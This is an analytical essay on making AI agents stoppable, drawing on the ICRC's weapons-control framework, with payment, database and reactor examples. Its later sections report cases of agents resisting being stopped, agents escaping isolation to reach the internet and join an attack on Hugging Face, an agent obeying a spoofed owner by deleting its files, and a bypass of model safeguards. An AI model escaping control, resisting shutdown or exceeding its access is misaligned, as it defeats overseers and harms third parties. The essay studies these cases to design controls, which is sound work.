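1. A person supervises the task live and can stop it before the commit point.
2. Where that is infeasible, the agent's authority expires without an order, and an independent backup also ends it.
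3. In both cases, the company limits how long the agent may work, what it may affect and how many consequential actions it may take.
4. If another method would keep the task stoppable, the company uses that method.

For agents, the last point should come first, because a company can often switch from instant transfers to a payment queue in an afternoon, while an army can choose only among the weapons it has and needs years to replace them. If all 40 supplier payments had gone through the five o'clock queue, none would have settled when the finance manager gave the order at 2:11, and the company could have kept all $200,000. On an ordinary day, the queue would have delayed the suppliers' payments by a few hours.

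Live supervision should count only if it fits the time budget with realistic figures. The company should run drills to measure how long staff take to notice a problem and how long a stop takes to reach every tool. A policy that names a supervisor is not enough. Perez cites Ben Green, who studied 41 policies on human oversight and concluded that they make the use of algorithms look legitimate by relying on checks that people cannot perform.

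Automatic monitors can shorten the time it takes to notice a problem. Perez also cites a study in which a simple monitor detected about 95% of an agent's violations an average of 3.7 steps before they happened. If each step takes ten seconds, that gives an average of 37 seconds' warning, which is enough for a program to pause the agent but far too little for the finance manager, who needs eleven and a half minutes. For this reason, Tomašev and colleagues would let some automated overseers stop agents. A person can then decide whether the work should resume, and no payments go out in the meantime.

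When people can't supervise an agent, it needs authority that expires unless renewed, and a backup safeguard that fails for different reasons, like the battery in a self-deactivating mine, which disables the mine when it runs down. For payments, the company's permission service could authorize the agent for five minutes at a time, while the bank enforces a daily limit that the company's software cannot raise.

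A limit on the number of actions is useful even when the stop is slow. Suppose an agent takes r actions a minute, the whole process of noticing and stopping takes t minutes, and the agent may take at most n actions before someone confirms that it should continue. Then:

largest loss = loss per action × the smaller of n and r × t.

The supplier agents send one instant payment of $5,000 a minute. In eleven and a half minutes they can send all ten that remain, so the company loses $50,000. With a limit of three payments, it loses at most $15,000. A company can calculate its limit by dividing the loss it is willing to accept by the loss from one action. If the result is less than one, no limit on the number of actions will be enough, and someone has to check each action before it takes effect.

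The ICRC also wants autonomous weapons confined to places without civilians, which makes a mistaken strike less likely to harm anyone. A company can similarly limit a payment agent to accounts that staff have already verified. The agent may still pay the wrong invoice, but the money goes to a supplier the company knows, who will probably return it.

### Four tasks compared

The table applies this order to four tasks. The supplier payment times come from the earlier example, and the nine seconds comes from the PocketOS case. The other times are rough estimates.

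| Task | Time to commit | Realistic time to notice | Mechanism needed | What remains unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a private document | No fixed limit while earlier versions exist | Hours or days, when someone next reads it | Saved versions, and an undo that keeps later edits | Decisions people made after reading the wrong version |
| Paying 40 suppliers | About a minute per instant transfer, three hours in the queue | 7 minutes after a warning, or days without one | The queue for every payment, a fresh permission check at five o'clock, a limit on instant transfers | Fraud that nobody discovers before five |
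| Changing a production database | Seconds (nine at PocketOS) | Minutes for an outage, weeks for subtle errors | A trial on a copy, delayed deletion by every route, backups the agent cannot reach | The outage during recovery, and data newer than the last backup |
| Sending a large irreversible transfer | Seconds | Often only after the money has arrived | A hold that cancels by default, and approval by someone who has checked the account independently | Deception that survives the check, and any news after release |

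Editing a document needs the least control. People may take days to notice a mistake, but they can still restore an earlier version, so watching the agent would probably take more effort than it saved. More control is needed if the agent shares the document, because a customer may read a mistaken price within a minute.

The company must keep database backups for longer than it takes to notice an error. If it keeps daily copies for 14 days and an error goes unnoticed for 30, every remaining copy contains the error. Staff would notice a deleted table immediately, but if an agent rounded every customer's balance to the nearest dollar, customers might not complain until they received their monthly statements. The company needs to keep some copies for months, in an account that the agent has no credentials for.

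Neither of the ICRC's main safeguards works for the irreversible transfer. Nobody can supervise and stop a payment that takes two seconds, and an agent with a five-minute lease can send the money in the first two seconds. Limiting the agent to one action would still allow the whole loss. The agent can prepare such a transfer, but someone else has to release it after confirming the recipient's account by a separate route, such as a known phone number. A four-hour hold gives this person time to act. If nobody responds, the system should cancel the transfer, because a late payment usually costs much less than a lost one.

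Large payments due within minutes are harder. A company buying a building may lose the deal if no one is available to approve the transfer. The company can complete the checks the day before and authorize one exact amount to one exact account, as in Santos-Grueiro's single-use reservations. The payment is then fast, but the company can do almost nothing in response to news on the day.

### Differences between weapons and agents

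An attacker has a duty to stop when particular facts become apparent, such as that the target is a hospital. A person who delegates a task to an agent may want to stop the agent for any reason, including a change of mind. The finance manager should be able to stop a payment run without proving that the supplier list is fraudulent. But an automatic monitor, or an employee without authority over the task, needs a list of specific triggers, which for the supplier payments could include a bank account that changed in the past week or a supplier that does not recognize its own invoice. The law of war is a useful model for these triggers, but not for the manager's right to withdraw the task.

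The feasibility condition is more problematic. In war, it excuses an attacker who cannot stop a weapon in the circumstances at the time. Under the same rule, a company could build an agent without a working stop and then argue that stopping it was infeasible. Companies design and test most agents in calm conditions, so the rules for them should depend on what was feasible when they built the agent or chose the method. The ICRC tries to close the same loophole for weapons, but companies have far less excuse than attackers in war for leaving it open.

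Agents also usually have better communications than weapons do. Armies hesitate to build weapons that stop on losing contact because an enemy could disable all of them by jamming their signals. Most office agents face no such enemy, so their authority can expire by default with little disruption. Attackers can still abuse or block a company's controls, as the Stryker attack showed, but the company usually loses only work.

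When the weapons model is too strict for agents, the most common reason is that the agent's actions can be undone. The ICRC's order includes nothing like restoration, because a person killed in a strike cannot be brought back. If an undo is quick, complete and tested, an agent may need less supervision than a weapon that could be recalled just as quickly. This is true of the private document but only partly true of the database, since restoring the data does not undo the disruption an outage caused customers.

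Agents can also resist being stopped, whereas the ICRC's order is based on the assumption that a weapon will not resist deactivation. Perez recounts an internal OpenAI test in July 2026, with reduced safeguards, in which about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate. They reached the open internet, and about 700 joined an attack on the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Because Hugging Face's defenses worked even though OpenAI had lost control of the agents, the case supports putting checks at the services an agent can affect as well as around the agent.

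Resistance may be much less common in ordinary work. In a benchmark of realistic, harmless scenarios that Perez cites, it was among the least frequent forms of misbehavior, at about 16%. That rate is high for an emergency control, but well below those in experiments designed to put models under pressure. Excessive obedience is also a problem. One agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed a display name to match the owner's. A stop order therefore needs proof of who sent it, and authority to halt an agent should not include authority to erase its work.

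### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping an agent that runs a continuous process may be more dangerous than letting it carry on, whereas a missile that crashes into an empty field has usually reached a safe state. Perez describes chemical plants where an abrupt stop can cause the release it was meant to prevent, so trained operators have to shut them down in a set order. Halting one train affects others on the railway network. Even pressing an escalator's stop button can injure riders, because the steps halt suddenly.

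Suppose an agent controls the cooling of a chemical reactor. Someone discovers that the agent is acting on false sensor readings and cuts off its authority. An orderly shutdown takes 40 minutes, but without cooling, the reactor overheats in 25. Revoking the agent's authority would therefore cause an accident, even though the stop worked. A five-minute lease would be worse, because a fault in the renewal service could cause the same accident even when the agent was working properly.

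The plant instead needs a simple conventional controller that can take over the cooling within a minute or two, using its own sensors. When the lease ends, control should pass to this controller, and operators can then shut the reactor down properly. In the time budget, enforcement ends when the controller has taken over and the temperature is stable. The plant should test the handover regularly. If it cannot make the handover reliable, the agent should be allowed to recommend settings but not control the valves.

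A safe stop also needs a plan for restarting. Tomašev and colleagues ask for procedures that let work resume safely if a stop turns out to have been unnecessary. For the reactor, someone has to establish why the readings were false before the agent takes over again. For the supplier payments, staff have to identify which payments settled before the stop, or the restarted agents may pay those suppliers twice. After the government's order of June 12, Anthropic restored access to its models in stages. A method of bypassing the models' safeguards had prompted the order, and Anthropic trained a filter to block that method before it finished restoring access on July 1.

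### Whether to borrow from the law of war

The best argument for borrowing from the law of war is that it deals directly with decisions that were right at launch and became wrong afterwards. Much of the AI guidance concentrates on approving actions beforehand or switching off a system that malfunctions. The supplier agents had valid approval and their software worked as designed, but the manager still needed to stop them because of an e-mail. Article 57 requires attackers to reconsider, and the ICRC connects that duty to how people design and choose weapons.

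Critics could reply that military law fits everyday software poorly. It governs trained forces that use a limited number of deadly weapons, often with legal advice. Millions of people use agents for tasks such as renaming files, and if they had to supervise every task live, they would tire and approve actions automatically, making the oversight useless. Many tasks have closer models, so a payment agent can follow the practices of banks and a trading agent those of brokers. Perez bases a theory of stopping on escalators, chemical plants and railways, without relying on the law of war.

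A more serious objection is that the law of war clearly requires an attacker to stop an unlawful attack but barely obliges a state to build weapons that can be stopped, and agents most need a rule of the second kind. Perez had two AI models classify about 1,400 reported incidents of harm from AI, of which 1,213 were suitable for analysis. In roughly 80% of those, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible in principle, physical and agentic systems mostly lacked the technical means, while systems that caused informational or economic harm mostly lacked someone with the authority to stop them. These figures are approximate because they rely on public reports and AI classification. But if agents mostly lack a means of being stopped, a duty to use whatever means exist would not help much.

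The ICRC's order of preference is therefore more useful to companies than Article 57, but states have not accepted the proposal, so it gives no legal authority to a rule for agents. Companies can best use it as a design method, with less supervision where people can easily undo the work and a tested handover where stopping is dangerous. Legislators need to add a duty to build the means to stop agents. Perez proposes requiring companies to maintain the capacity to stop an agentic system at every point where someone can halt it. Such a law would also need a time limit and a test, because otherwise a company could comply with a stop button that takes an hour to work.
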